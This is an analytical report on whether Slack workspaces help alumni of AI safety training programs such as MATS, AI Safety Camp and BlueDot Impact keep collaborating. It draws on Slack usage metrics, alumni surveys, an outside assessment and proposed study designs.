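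MATS's extension has since become much larger, with 70 to 80 fellows in recent cohorts, according to the job advertisement *Extension Program Manager* (2026). MATS was hiring two managers, at £75,000 to £130,000 a year each, to run everything from arrival to departure, including workshops and events. It has also advertised for a London community manager to meet fellows one-to-one and organise socials, among other duties (*Community Manager, London*). Either program manager's salary would be more than the cost of a year of Slack's Pro plan for all 631 alumni.

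An extension mostly postpones deciding what happens to the workspace. When the extension ends, fellows leave for different employers and cities, and some have nothing lined up. Several alumni of the 2024 extension wanted mentoring, research management or career coaching to continue, and also suggested occasional remote talks and discussion groups. MATS was unsure whether these would be worth the cost. The talks would be the easiest to try, since current fellows have to practise presenting their work anyway and alumni could join by video.

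### AI Safety Camp: the team decides

AI Safety Camp leaves teams free to continue after the program, and it stated this policy in almost the same words in its calls for 2024 and 2026. After the 2023 edition, the organisers wrote that most of the fourteen teams were carrying on.

This freedom suits volunteers, who might not apply if they had to promise six months, but it also lets a team drift apart without deciding to. The call for the 2026 edition put the final presentations on 24 to 27 April, five days after project work ended, and for many teams that would be the last fixed date. The lead should ask each member before then whether they want to continue. A specific proposal, such as "six more weeks to finish the paper, with a call every Monday", is much easier to agree to than "let's keep in touch", and the team can extend it later.

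The team should also decide who owns and pays for its Slack workspace, if it has one. At least two members should have owner rights, because a lead who starts a new job in May might not respond when someone needs access in August.

AI Safety Camp leaves a record of its projects outside the teams' own chats. *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, the announcement that closed the 2024 edition, links to project summaries, outputs, recordings of the final presentations and contact information for every team. Someone who wants to build on a project can find its team even if they last used their chat two years ago. Other programs could do the same with little effort, although contact details go out of date and someone should check them once a year.

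### BlueDot: a community Slack and many events

BlueDot Impact advertises on its *Technical AI Safety* course page that job leads, collaboration opportunities and technical debate appear in its community Slack "daily", and that many participants stay connected long after the course. BlueDot wrote this to attract applicants and gives no numbers. A few job posts a day are plausible with more than 10,000 alumni, but a dozen people could be writing them all.

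Alumni have other reasons to stay in touch with BlueDot. They can apply for its Rapid Grants or, after the technical course, for a project sprint in which they work with an expert to produce a piece of research or engineering. Either one gives them a reason to look for a collaborator, and Slack is an obvious place to ask.

BlueDot Impact's events calendar is also fuller than most programs could manage. In spring 2026, it listed a governance club, a cybersecurity reading group, hackathons, socials in London and San Francisco, and meetups for people in Canada and Spain. At BlueDot's weekly paper-reading club on AI evaluations, one person presents for 20 to 30 minutes before a discussion, according to its *AI Safety Evals*. Members can sign up to present, which commits at least one of them to attending.

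Joshua Landes hosted or co-hosted 14 of the 20 events on one page of that calendar. A program that depends so much on one organiser should make sure others can take over. The reading club had three other regular hosts and ran at least one session without Landes, so it was in a good position to continue.

BlueDot has also opened a video room for alumni and current participants interested in technical safety. The room has no agenda or schedule, and people can join at any hour through the same Zoom link. BlueDot Impact's *Launching the Technical AI Safety Club* said somebody would usually be there, but it was an invitation to the launch, written before anyone could know whether that would be true.

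An always-open room needs a lot of visitors. If 50 alumni each dropped in for one hour a week at random times, a person arriving would find it empty about three times out of four. With 200 alumni, it would still be empty about three times in ten. Real visits would cluster in the evenings, which would help people in the busiest time zones but not everyone else. An agreed hour, such as Tuesdays at 7 p.m. in London, would bring a small group together far more reliably.

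BlueDot also launched a separate community website for people who had finished its Future of AI course, which takes less than two hours. People admitted to its other courses could join too, according to BlueDot Impact's *Future of AI Community Launch*. A separate site keeps large numbers of casual learners out of the Slack, but it gives everyone else one more place to check.

Alumni register for these events on an events site and meet on Zoom or in person, so the events aren't evidence that people use the Slack workspace. The reading club could do well even if nobody posted in the channels.

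### What to count, and what Slack shows

The easiest number to find is how many people are active. Slack counts someone as a weekly active member if they read or sent at least one message in a channel or direct message, and it gives a separate count of members who posted. Both figures cover the current day and the previous seven, so weekly comparisons work best when the figures are checked at the same time on the same day of the week.

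Readers matter more in an alumni workspace than in a research team's workspace. A jobs channel with 300 readers is useful even if only four people post in it, but a questions channel with as many readers isn't if nobody replies. An organiser needs to know how many people read and how many post, preferably for each channel.

How much they can see depends on the plan, as Slack's help pages and Salesforce's *Access Slack Usage Data* explain.

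| Plan | Activity data available |
|---|---|
| Free | Basic figures for the whole workspace |
| Pro | Also figures for each member and each public channel |
| Business+ | The same, plus a tool for message activity |
| Enterprise | Also figures for private channels, for administrators with permission |

On the free plan, the organiser can't see which channels people read. The Pro and Business+ plans show this only for public channels, so a course's administrators would have to ask members whether its private cohort channels are still in use.

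Automatic posts can make a channel look more active than it is. Slack's "messages posted" figure for a channel includes messages from apps and bots, so an alumni channel with a bot that shares 40 job advertisements a month would show at least 40 messages a month even if no people posted. Slack's separate figure for messages posted by members is a better measure, and it's worth leaving out posts by the program's own staff too.

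Slack also shows what share of messages people send in public channels, private channels and direct messages. Salesforce's *Analyze Member Activity*, a training page for administrators, treats a high share of direct messages as a possible problem because others cannot easily find the information in them. That makes sense for a company, but among alumni a high share may mean that people met in the open channels and have started working together, as the organisers hoped. If nearly all messages are private, though, a newcomer sees an empty workspace and has no way to join in.

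On paid plans, the figures for each member include total messages and messages in channels, so subtracting the second from the first should show roughly how many direct messages someone sends. Staff should be careful with this, because Slack advises against using the data to judge individuals, and alumni may not expect their old program to look at these figures.

The share of questions answered is probably the most useful measure, but Slack's dashboard doesn't show it. An organiser can work it out by hand in half an hour by listing every question that alumni asked in the open channels last month and counting how many got a useful answer within, say, three working days. If nine out of twelve did, the workspace is still worth joining, even if it was silent on most days. If only three did, it has a problem that more announcements won't fix. With so few questions, one month's result can mislead,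 so it's better to combine three months.

### A half-life, and why it can mislead

Organisers can also estimate how quickly people are leaving. The following numbers are invented. Suppose 80 people post in the last week of a program and 20 post in a week two months later. If the number falls by the same proportion each week, it follows this formula, where *h* is the half-life, the time it takes for the number to halve:

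posters after *t* weeks = 80 × (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

Going from 80 posters to 20 in eight weeks takes two halvings, so the half-life is four weeks and the group is losing about 16% of its posters each week. At that rate, five people would still be posting at week sixteen.

Two counts aren't enough to tell whether the fall is that regular. Perhaps 15 of the 80 are enthusiasts who will post every week for years, and only the other 65 are drifting away. For the total to be 20 by week eight, the 65 must fall to five, which is a half-life of about 2.2 weeks. The table compares the two possibilities.

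| Weeks after the program | Everyone leaves at the same rate | 15 people always stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 40 | 33 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 |
| 12 | 10 | 16 |
| 16 | 5 | 15 |

Both fit the first and third rows exactly, but one ends with a nearly inactive workspace and the other with a stable group of 15. A third count at week twelve would help tell them apart. An organiser with only the first two counts should wait before closing anything.

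Where the organiser looks for posters matters just as much. Suppose the counts of 80 and 20 covered only the open channels, and three teams of five had moved to group direct messages soon after the program. At week eight, 35 people would be posting in the workspace, not 20. At week sixteen, the open channels might have the predicted five posters while members of all three teams were still messaging their teammates daily. Closing the workspace because only five people seemed to use it would cut off 15 who were doing research together.

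Slack's count of members who posted should include these teams, because it also covers messages sent outside channels. It would miss a team that had moved to WhatsApp, and it doesn't show whether people are finishing a paper or planning a dinner. Before closing a workspace, the organiser should email everyone to ask whether they still use it and for what.

New rounds can also hide a decline. If another 80 people join just as the last 80 leave, the total hardly changes, even though no alumni remain. On paid plans, Slack records the date each member first signed in, so an administrator can sort people by round and count each round separately. MATS's cohorts overlap, so without separate counts its total would be almost meaningless as a measure of alumni activity.

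### AISafety.com's activity ratings

AISafety.com's directory, *In-person AI safety communities*, contains the only public comparison of these workspaces. It gives each community one of four activity ratings. The table shows the ratings of ten communities for which the directory lists only Slack as a platform. Most of the ratings come from the version dated 30 March 2026, but the AI Alignment Slack's rating comes from another copy of the list.

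| Rating | Communities on Slack |
|---|---|
| Very active | AI Alignment Slack, BlueDot Impact Community, EA Anywhere, EA Groups, Altruismo Eficaz y Racionalidad |
| Active | Beneficial AI Foundation, AI Safety Global Society |
| Semi-active | AI Safety for Lawyers, AGI Moratorium HQ |
| Inactive | Alignment Ecosystem Slack |

The inactive workspace is an invitation-only one for people who build up the field, so a committed membership evidently isn't enough to keep a workspace going. Three of the five very active ones are general effective altruism or rationalist communities where AI safety is only one subject. They may be busy partly because they can draw on a wider range of people and topics.

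The directory doesn't explain how the ratings are assigned. Community members maintain AISafety.com's lists, and the site has relied heavily on volunteers, according to its launch announcement, *AISafety.com*. Robertson, who helps maintain the site, published a schedule under which the team checks the whole communities list every three months and may ask organisers for updates every six. The schedule doesn't cover how the team judges activity. The team could be looking at messages, asking organisers or going by general impressions.

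The ratings are even harder to interpret for groups that also meet in person. Safe AI Germany is rated "very active" and has both local groups and a Slack, so its rating might reflect well-attended meetings even if the Slack is quiet.

A rating can also be several months old, a long time for a workspace with a half-life of four weeks. It is still a reasonable guide to which communities to try first. Before relying on a community, a prospective member could ask a current member when an ordinary member last posted a question and whether anyone answered.

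## What is known about collaboration after the programs

Most organisers hope that alumni will keep working together, but a busy Slack workspace is only an indirect sign that they do, because teams can finish papers without posting there and active alumni channels may not lead to any research. Better evidence comes from alumni surveys, an assessment that AI Safety Camp commissioned, and lists of what its teams published. These sources mostly cover who met a collaborator, found a job or finished a paper, and none of them covers how much those people used Slack.

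### Whom MATS alumni met

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) responded. Among respondents, 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS, 54% had met a mentor or adviser, and 15% had made none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about.

MATS published no figure for how many alumni were still working with a collaborator a year after meeting them, but some of the alumni comments describe lasting ties. One alumnus had discussed research with their mentor continuously for almost two years. Another had met researchers who later asked for comments on drafts. A third had joined a shared AI safety office after MATS and made many further connections there.

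MATS also asked what would help alumni now, and 46% said more connections to research collaborators. If all 72 respondents answered both questions, about 45 had met a collaborator and 33 wanted more connections, so at least six were in both groups. Perhaps their first collaborator had taken a job elsewhere, or their next project needed someone with different skills. The need was probably greatest among the 29% doing alignment research independently, since they had no colleagues by default. One alumnus described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

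The 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni in total, so about 85 didn't respond. The true share who met a collaborator could be anywhere from 29%, if none of those 85 did, to 83%, if all of them did. It is probably somewhat below the reported 63%, because alumni who met a collaborator were probably more likely to answer the survey.

### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. The results appear in MATS (2026), a website that analyses how the program selects fellows. The site lists no author or publisher. Someone working for MATS almost certainly wrote it, because it uses internal application data and mentors' evaluations and recommends changes to the next selection round. However, it reads like an internal document rather than an official report.

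The analysis covers 106 of the 123 people. It counts how many credited MATS with helping them in each of several ways.

| How MATS helped | Alumni |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

These add up to 126, so people could evidently choose more than one. If the counts come from the 106 people analysed, 23% credited their connections. Skills come first in the table, but according to the commentary on the same page, alumni mention them less often than connections and credentials. The counts are the better guide.

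The two surveys had different questions, so the difference between 63% and 23% doesn't show a decline. In the first, people reported whether they had met a collaborator, and in the second, they reported what had helped them. Someone who still writes papers with a friend from MATS might have ticked only "skills" in the second survey. The analysis doesn't include how many people were still working together. According to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, so the results should be treated as an upper bound on what MATS achieves.

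### An assessment of AI Safety Camp

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined 17 training programs. Of these, only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Arb Research, a research consultancy, carried out the assessment and reported in 2024.

Arb disclosed that its directors were camp alumni with friends in the community. One director co-authored the assessment. A colleague led the investigation independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication.

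The evaluators searched for publications by 101 participants in three online editions of the camp. They found that 21 had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp. Eight of those had little earlier research experience and had plausibly changed career because of the camp. From this, the lead evaluator estimated that 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have.

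That estimate provides almost no evidence about whether teams stayed together. To isolate the camp's effect on careers, the evaluators excluded papers from the camp projects and any follow-on work, which are the papers a team still working together would be most likely to write.

In a separate survey that did cover contact between participants, the median respondent had interacted with five other people from the camp since it ended, and several had interacted with 10 to 15. Camp teams usually have three to five members, so most of the five might be former teammates. Two respondents said they had started AI safety collaborations, unrelated to their camp project, with people they had met there.

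Fewer than 10% of participants (24 of 249) answered the survey, and the evaluators gave more weight to the publication search. The five contacts are probably typical of alumni who still care enough about the camp to answer a survey.

One critic of the assessment also thought the editions were too different to evaluate together, because the earliest were in person and attracted a smaller, more committed group. The evaluators agreed and had relied mainly on the later online editions. Another critic doubted that anyone would publish strongly negative findings about an organisation that was paying them. An organiser replied that the payment was a one-off and that the camp had asked for an honest evaluation. The critic thought this helped only a little, because people in a small field expect to deal with each other again.

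The payment is a reason for caution about the headline estimate. It matters less for the figures on contact, where the low response rate is a much bigger problem. Some errors also made AI Safety Camp look less successful. In comments on its fundraiser, an organiser admitted missing a former participant's follow-up grant and two of the four alumni then working at Apollo Research.

### Which camp teams carried on

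AI Safety Camp keeps a public list of papers, posts and software from its projects. Its clearest example of a lasting team comes from the fourth edition, which was held online. Four people studied what it means for an AI system to be directed at a goal, and three of them kept researching together after the camp. They published a series of posts on the subject.

According to the camp's list, one of the three, Adam Shimi, was already working on goal-directedness before the camp and would probably have written about as much without it. Shimi may have gained two collaborators from the camp, but not a research topic.

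Other projects lasted long enough to produce papers much later. A team at the first camp began a paper in early 2018, published it in December 2020 and had it accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. The four authors may not have talked regularly throughout that time, since a paper can sit untouched for months.

The organisers' statements are more optimistic than the list. After the 2021 edition, AI Safety Camp wrote that most of its six teams were continuing and that readers could expect more detailed write-ups. The table compares each team's plans with what appears in the camp's list.

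| Subject of the 2021 project | Plans at the end of the camp | Work in the camp's list |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing neural networks into parts | Continue over the summer | None |
| Cooperation over shared resources | None stated | Software and a retrospective |
| AI agents that learn the wrong goal | None stated | Posts and a conference paper |
| Balancing several objectives | Workshop talk and journal article | Posts and the journal article |
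| Agents that ask for help when unsure | Some members to continue | Software |
| Visualising what drives an agent's behaviour | Improve the method and extend the analysis | None |

The list records a finished paper or post for three of the six teams, only software for one, and nothing for two. The team working on several objectives carried out its plan exactly, including the choice of journal. People add their own work to the list, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a team gave up, but the list gives little support to the claim that most of the teams were continuing.

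The list also credits Lee Sharkey, who had been on the visualisation team, with helping on the project about agents that learn the wrong goal. This slightly supports giving all of a program's teams somewhere to meet, since a team that talks only in its own chat can't find help like this. But the two teams could just as well have met at one of the camp's online weekends.

The claim that most of the fourteen teams in the 2023 edition were carrying on needs similar caution. AI Safety Camp had published the same sentence two years earlier, word for word. The claim also described only what teams intended just after their final presentations, when enthusiasm is likely to be high.

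Some of those teams kept going. One that studied how AI models solve mazes published a paper with twelve authors in December 2023, about half a year after the camp. Another expected to finish a report on the neuroscience of human values within a few months, but the camp lists only an essay by one team member. A third planned to keep drafting text for European AI safety standards until the end of the year, with new people joining. If it succeeded, the results would be in a committee's documents rather than a list of papers, so counting publications could miss a team that was working well.

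### When the project continues but the team doesn't

Team lists from several editions also show that some participants return. Alice Rigg was on a nine-person team in 2024 that tried to work out how neural networks compute their answers. A seven-person project with the same name ran in 2025, and Rigg was the only member from the first team. Kola Ayonrinde, who was also on the 2024 team, joined a different 2025 project on a closely related subject.

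The 2023 team that studied how to keep an AI from pursuing its goal too aggressively also broke up, but two of its members, Benjamin Kolb and Simon Fischer, worked together again in 2024 on a team with a similar subject. In 2025 Kolb apparently led a third project, with four people who hadn't been on either earlier team.

In these projects, the subject and one or two people carried on, while most of their teammates changed. An organiser would miss this by looking only at the original teams' channels, where the projects would seem to have ended, or only at the research, which would suggest that the collaborations had survived. The pattern suits the camp's format, because a project lead can recruit a new team every year. It also means that a team's old Slack channel may be of little use to the people continuing its work, which is another reason to keep decisions in a shared document.

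AI Safety Camp published somewhat more specific information about what teams did after its 2025 edition. Three of the five people on a project about trust between AI agents were still meeting regularly. A much larger team studying how AI models handle equations planned to continue checking its early results. Regular meetings are better evidence of continued collaboration than a plan, but the organisers published both updates too soon after the camp to show what happened a year later.

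### What BlueDot's 25% measures

BlueDot Impact says on its homepage that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". This figure measures job outcomes and doesn't show whether graduates stayed in touch with their course groups. Contact could even fall among those who find roles, because people who start demanding jobs have less time for old groups.

The figure is also hard to interpret as a claim about jobs. Thomas-Walters notes that BlueDot doesn't define "impactful role", say how many graduates the percentage is based on or explain how it was calculated. If the 25% applied to all 10,000 alumni, it would mean 2,500 people, and BlueDot estimates that the whole field has a few thousand. Its graduates might make up that much of the field, particularly if some already worked in it, but it seems more likely that the definition is broad or that the percentage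 covers a smaller group of graduates.

BlueDot is typical in this respect. Thomas-Walters found that only two of the 17 programs had published a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Thomas-Walters used AI to find the figures and checked each one against the program's own pages.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program's main goal was to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that an updated analysis of its impact was under way. This reasonable goal helps explain why MATS has better information about its alumni's jobs than about their friendships. But a program that advertises its community should measure it too, which would take only one extra survey question: "In the past six months, have you worked on anything with someone you met here?"

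### Four months after a retreat

The closest evidence on that question comes from an event much shorter than any of these programs. A three-day retreat in Berlin in 2023 brought together 67 people who worked on AI safety or planned to. Magdalena Wache, one of the two organisers, described the results in *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective*.

In the feedback form, participants reported an average of 6.7 new people in the field they would feel comfortable asking for a small favour, such as half an hour's feedback on a draft. Eighteen people planned to contact others from the retreat for feedback, research discussions or collaboration. Wache followed up four months later and got 36 replies. Twenty-six people had made connections they found useful, and seven had started research collaborations.

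Nine people said in the feedback form that they wanted to start a project. Wache would have guessed that about five would do it, but more than nine did. This reflects well on the camp's organisers and shows that people don't always overstate their plans at the end of an event.

Survey respondents described the retreat's effects in a free text field, and Wache sorted the answers into categories afterwards, so anyone who started a collaboration but forgot to mention it wouldn't be counted. Wache did leave out projects that people said they would have started anyway. The seven people may also represent fewer than seven collaborations, because two of them could have been working with each other.

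The table shows these results alongside those from MATS and AI Safety Camp. The last column gives the lowest possible share of all participants who had such a tie, counting everyone who didn't answer the survey as having none.

| Kind of tie | Share of respondents | Lowest possible share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| MATS: met a research collaborator | 63% of 72 | 29% of about 157 |
| Retreat: made a useful connection | 72% of 36 | 39% of 67 |
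| Retreat: started a research collaboration | 19% of 36 | 10% of 67 |
| AI Safety Camp: started a new collaboration outside the original project | 8% of 24 | 1% of 249 |

The groups are too different to rank. The camp's figure leaves out people who continued their original project, while everyone at the retreat had no existing project to continue. The retreat's two rows can be compared with each other because they come from the same people, and nearly four times as many had made a useful connection as had started working with someone. No published survey shows whether MATS alumni were similar, but if they were, far fewer than 63% would have gone on to do research with the people they met.

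### Did Slack have anything to do with it?

Some collaborations last beyond the programs, and participants in some of these programs share a Slack workspace. The workspace may help people keep working together, but there are at least four other possible explanations.

Meeting in person can help people start collaborating. The retreat led to research collaborations after only three days, without months of messages beforehand. Wache argues that events make it easier to approach people, because you can walk over to someone and leave if the conversation goes nowhere, while an online call needs an introduction and a reason. One MATS alumnus thought they couldn't have developed the same connections outside Berkeley. But in-person contact can't be essential, since the goal-directedness team met through an online camp.

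People also need time to work together, which often requires funding. Two researchers with six months of funding will find a way to talk whether or not their old channel stays open. Follow-on projects from AI Safety Camp had raised about $600,000 in grants when Arb assessed it, and the median funded project initially received $20,000. In the 2024 extension of MATS, when fellows generally had outside funding, 75% published their results in some form.

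A shared employer can do even more to keep people working together. MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and about 10% have co-founded organisations or research teams. A participant in the camp's 2022 online edition later wrote that their project was basically continuing at Apollo Research, where about four of the six people on the interpretability team had attended some edition of the camp. These people now have salaries, regular meetings and presumably their company's own chat. But shared employment is only partly a rival explanation. If two people found a company because they got on well during a program, their jobs are one way the program's ties have lasted.

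The last explanation is that programs select people who would have found each other anyway. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field without the program. Many people at the Berlin retreat had already been through MATS, AI Safety Camp or a similar program, so they weren't new to the field.

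Even a survey that recorded Slack use could easily make Slack appear to increase collaboration when it doesn't. In an invented example, 40 of 100 alumni have funding to stay in the field. Funded alumni are more likely to use Slack and to collaborate, but Slack itself has no effect on collaboration.

| Alumni | Number | Still collaborating |
|---|---|---|
| Funded, active on Slack | 30 | 15 (50%) |
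| Funded, inactive | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Unfunded, active on Slack | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Unfunded, inactive | 50 | 5 (10%) |

Of the 40 people active on Slack, 16 (40%) are collaborating, compared with 10 (17%) of the 60 inactive people. An organiser who didn't ask about funding would think that Slack more than doubled the chance of collaborating. Collaboration can also cause Slack activity, because two people writing a paper together have a reason to open Slack that others lack.

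The best direct evidence for Slack is that alumni of MATS's 2024 extension found its workspace helpful for leads on jobs and collaborations. This doesn't show how many collaborations began there, or how many of those would have started anyway through an email or a conversation at a conference.

Slack probably matters more for making relationships easy to maintain than for creating them. Two people who trust each other can stay in touch with a message every few weeks, and the workspace saves them looking up an address. Slack would then be useful but easy to replace, since they could use WhatsApp instead.

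### How a program could find out

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who were narrowly accepted by a program with those who narrowly missed out. The two groups should be similar at the start, so a later difference in their careers would probably be due to the program. Researchers could use public profiles and papers to check many of the results, including how often people co-author. A single program may have too few applicants near the cutoff, so several would need to pool their data.

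This would be a good test of MATS as a whole, but accepted fellows get a mentor, a stipend, an office, colleagues and a Slack workspace all at once. If they collaborated more, nobody could tell whether Slack was responsible.

A program could test the workspace separately by inviting a randomly chosen half of its alumni to a new alumni channel now and the other half six months later. Just before inviting the second half, it would ask everyone whether they had started working with another alumnus. Nobody would lose access to an existing channel, and the delay would be short enough to seem fair.

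This test is difficult because it needs so many people. Suppose 10% of alumni would start a collaboration without the channel. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, the program would need about 200 people in each half. To detect a rise to 15%, it would need nearly 700. A MATS cohort of 120 would give 60 in each half, enough to detect only a very large effect. BlueDot has enough alumni for the larger version, if enough of them answer the survey.

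A smaller program can still learn from asking each continuing team which app it uses to communicate and what would have happened without the Slack workspace. AI Safety Camp could ask 27 project leads both questions in one email. Answers to the second question would be guesses, but if 20 of the teams had moved to another app by June, the organisers would know not to spend much money on Slack.

### Is a silent workspace a failure?

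There is a good case for treating a quiet Slack as normal after a program ends. These programs are short by design, and many people join them to find out whether the work suits them. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, Steiner estimated that about 35% of the camp's value came from testing this and another 30% from showing one's ability to future employers. Creating lasting groups was on Steiner's list of possible purposes but not among the top three. Steiner also counted it as a success that some participants decided alignment research wasn't for them, and those people have no reason to keep reading a channel about it.

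People who stay in the field may leave the workspace for equally good reasons. In MATS's 2024 survey, 49% of respondents were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and most of those probably had colleagues to talk to. Research discussions also tend to become more private as they become more serious, because a team won't want 600 alumni to read its unpublished results. An alumni channel that is empty because everyone has a job or a private group has served its purpose.

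The 15% of MATS respondents who had made none of the listed connections probably had few private groups to move to, and an independent researcher doesn't get a new set of colleagues when the program ends. The open channels may be the easiest way for these people to find someone to work with. Well-connected alumni lose little by leaving, but their departure leaves the people who still need help with nobody to ask. A list of successful collaborations is therefore least likely to include the members who suffer most from a silent workspace.

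One of the camp's organisers, replying to Steiner, wrote that connections with other aspiring researchers had mattered a lot for some alumni's careers. Useful contacts can justify some effort even if they are rare. Wache similarly argues that meeting ten more people can be worthwhile for researchers who already know 200, if one of the ten turns out to be a good collaborator.

Silence is more likely to be a normal end for a small team's channel, where five people may have finished a paper and taken different jobs, than for a workspace that a program still advertises as a community. This is particularly so when 46% of alumni in a survey say they want more collaborators. An organiser can find out whether the silence is a problem by emailing alumni to ask whether they are looking for someone to work with and where they have looked. If 30 people are looking and none of them thought of trying the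 workspace, introducing them to each other by email would probably help more than trying to revive it.
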